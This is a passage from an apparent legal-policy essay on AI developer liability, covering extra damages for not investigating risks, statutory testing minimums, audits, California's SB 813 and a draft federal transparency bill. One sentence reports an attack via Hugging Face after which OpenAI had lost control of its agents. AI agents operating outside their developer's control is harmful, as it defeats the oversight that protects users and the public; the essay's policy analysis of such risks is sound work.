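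Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest two alternatives that would leave plaintiffs with full access to the evidence. Lawmakers could require developers to investigate and document their risks, or specify that doing so counts as evidence of care. Under the second rule, a developer would get some credit for a frank report, even if the plaintiff read it to the jury. The credit should be small if the developer found a serious danger and released the model unchanged.

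### Extra damages for failing to look

Ramakrishnan considers making it more expensive for developers to remain ignorant of harmful incidents. A developer that lost a case over an incident it had not discovered and disclosed would pay extra damages as well as compensation. In a milder version, it would pay the extra damages only if it had not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident. The extra damages could go to the plaintiff or the government.

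The Hugging Face attack shows how much the choice of version could matter. OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of its agents. A court applying the gentler version would ask whether OpenAI's monitoring had been reasonable, while a court applying the stricter one would give more weight to OpenAI's failure to discover the attack itself.

A second proposal would impose extra damages on a developer that had not hired competent, independent experts to periodically investigate the relevant kind of risk. A developer could not avoid the extra damages by writing a vaguer framework, because they would depend on whether it had hired the experts. This is an advantage over the ordinary use of frameworks as evidence. Some injured people would receive more compensation, and none would receive less.

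The main objection is that a developer pays extra damages only if it loses, and not investigating can help it win. Suppose the award would be $100 million. A developer that investigated and found the danger has a 40% chance of losing, so its expected cost is $40 million. One that never investigated has a 30% chance of losing, because the plaintiff has a harder time proving causation, so its expected cost is $30 million. Raising the award against the second developer by half brings its expected cost to $45 million, making investigation cheaper. But if not investigating cuts the chance of losing to 10%, the court would have to more than quadruple the award to make investigation cheaper.

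Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion without a calculation, doubting that any change to liability rules could adequately offset the incentive to avoid finding out. Extra damages also do little to deter a developer that can't pay them. Ramakrishnan worries that a developer facing a ruinous claim would take more risks, hoping to earn enough from a more powerful model to survive. For catastrophes, Ramakrishnan therefore suggests making directors and senior officers personally liable if their company had not employed independent investigators, because they would have something to lose even when the company did not.

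Another of Ramakrishnan's proposals would allow penalties against a developer that caused a catastrophe if it had left out a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer used, and if that precaution could plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. The plaintiff would not have to prove an industry custom or find a published promise. Developers might respond by copying every precaution a rival tried, including useless ones, although the requirement that the omission plausibly mattered should limit this. The hospital patient could not use the rule, because it covers only catastrophic harm.

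### What would a legal minimum change?

In the earlier example, testing and expected liability together cost the developer $5 million if it promised outside testing and did it, and $3 million if it promised little and tested little, so it could save $2 million by promising less. If a statute required two weeks of outside testing from every large developer, the developer could no longer lawfully save that money. If juries treated a violation like a broken promise, skipping the testing would cost the developer $6 million in expected liability, so obeying the law would be cheaper.

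A statutory minimum would also help the hospital patient argue negligence per se. One objection to basing that argument on SB 53 is that each developer writes its own standard. That objection would disappear if lawmakers set one test for every developer. The patient would still need to show that lawmakers meant to prevent attacks on this scale.

A legal minimum doesn't push developers to promise more than it requires, so a developer that usually tests for four weeks might promise only the required two. A detailed requirement can also become obsolete as models change, and developers may then spend money on an outdated test instead of a better one. Negligence law can partly make up for these problems if courts treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care but not as conclusive proof.

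Lawmakers could instead require precise commitments without prescribing the test. A statute might make every developer state who will test its models, for how long, and what result would stop a release. A developer could still set an easy target, but everyone could see how easy it was, and a plaintiff could compare it directly with a rival's. The requirement would remove much of the legal benefit of vague wording such as "where appropriate".

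Lawmakers face a similar choice with audits, which can check developers against their own frameworks or against an outside standard. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the first kind, which makes a broken promise more likely to come to light. That helps plaintiffs but gives a cautious lawyer one more reason to delete the promise. An audit against an outside standard avoids that problem because the developer can't make the audit easier by promising less.

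California nearly created such a standard. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the June 2026 version of the bill would have set up a commission to publish minimum standards, based on existing state law, and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded those minimums. The advanced standards could have given ambitious developers something more definite to promise. The enacted law has neither the commission nor the two levels of standards.

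The committee's analysis also describes a proposal from Anthropic for compulsory outside evaluation. The evaluator would see a developer's unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models and state in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. Such a review could help a plaintiff more than the framework itself, because it would be an expert opinion formed before the accident by someone the plaintiff had not hired.

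But AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) points to a shortage of qualified independent auditors and warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of improving safety. Developers may also favour lenient auditors. SB 813 partly addresses this by barring the organisations it recognises from accepting payment that depends on the result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the following year.

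### A proposal for a federal law

Ball has also drafted a federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), which relies more on the common law than the safe harbour plan does. Its opening section states that tort law suits AI better than fixed regulations or licences. Under the draft, courts hearing common-law claims should consider how the developer distributed the model and who had material control over it when the harm happened. But it creates no new claim, defence or presumption, so it mostly leaves negligence law as it is.

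The draft would require more precise frameworks than the state laws do. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over three years would have to publish their criteria for stopping training or deployment, the conditions a model must meet before release, and the roles of the people responsible. The hospital patient could probably find a definite commitment in such a framework. Unlike California's law, the draft does not expressly require developers to follow their frameworks, although the Federal Trade Commission could treat a false framework as deceptive.

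The draft's effect on state law is less clear. For three years, states could not adopt or enforce "new substantive obligations" on how developers build, test or release models in four areas, including mental health and disclosure. That might suspend the state disclosure laws, depending on what counts as new. The draft preserves general laws only if they don't impose obligations on developers about training, evaluation or release. OpenAI could argue that a negligence verdict for Adam Raine's family based on rushed testing imposes such an obligation. The family would have the better argument, because the draft elsewhere lists the common law among the state powers it preserves. A sentence expressly protecting negligence claims would settle the question.
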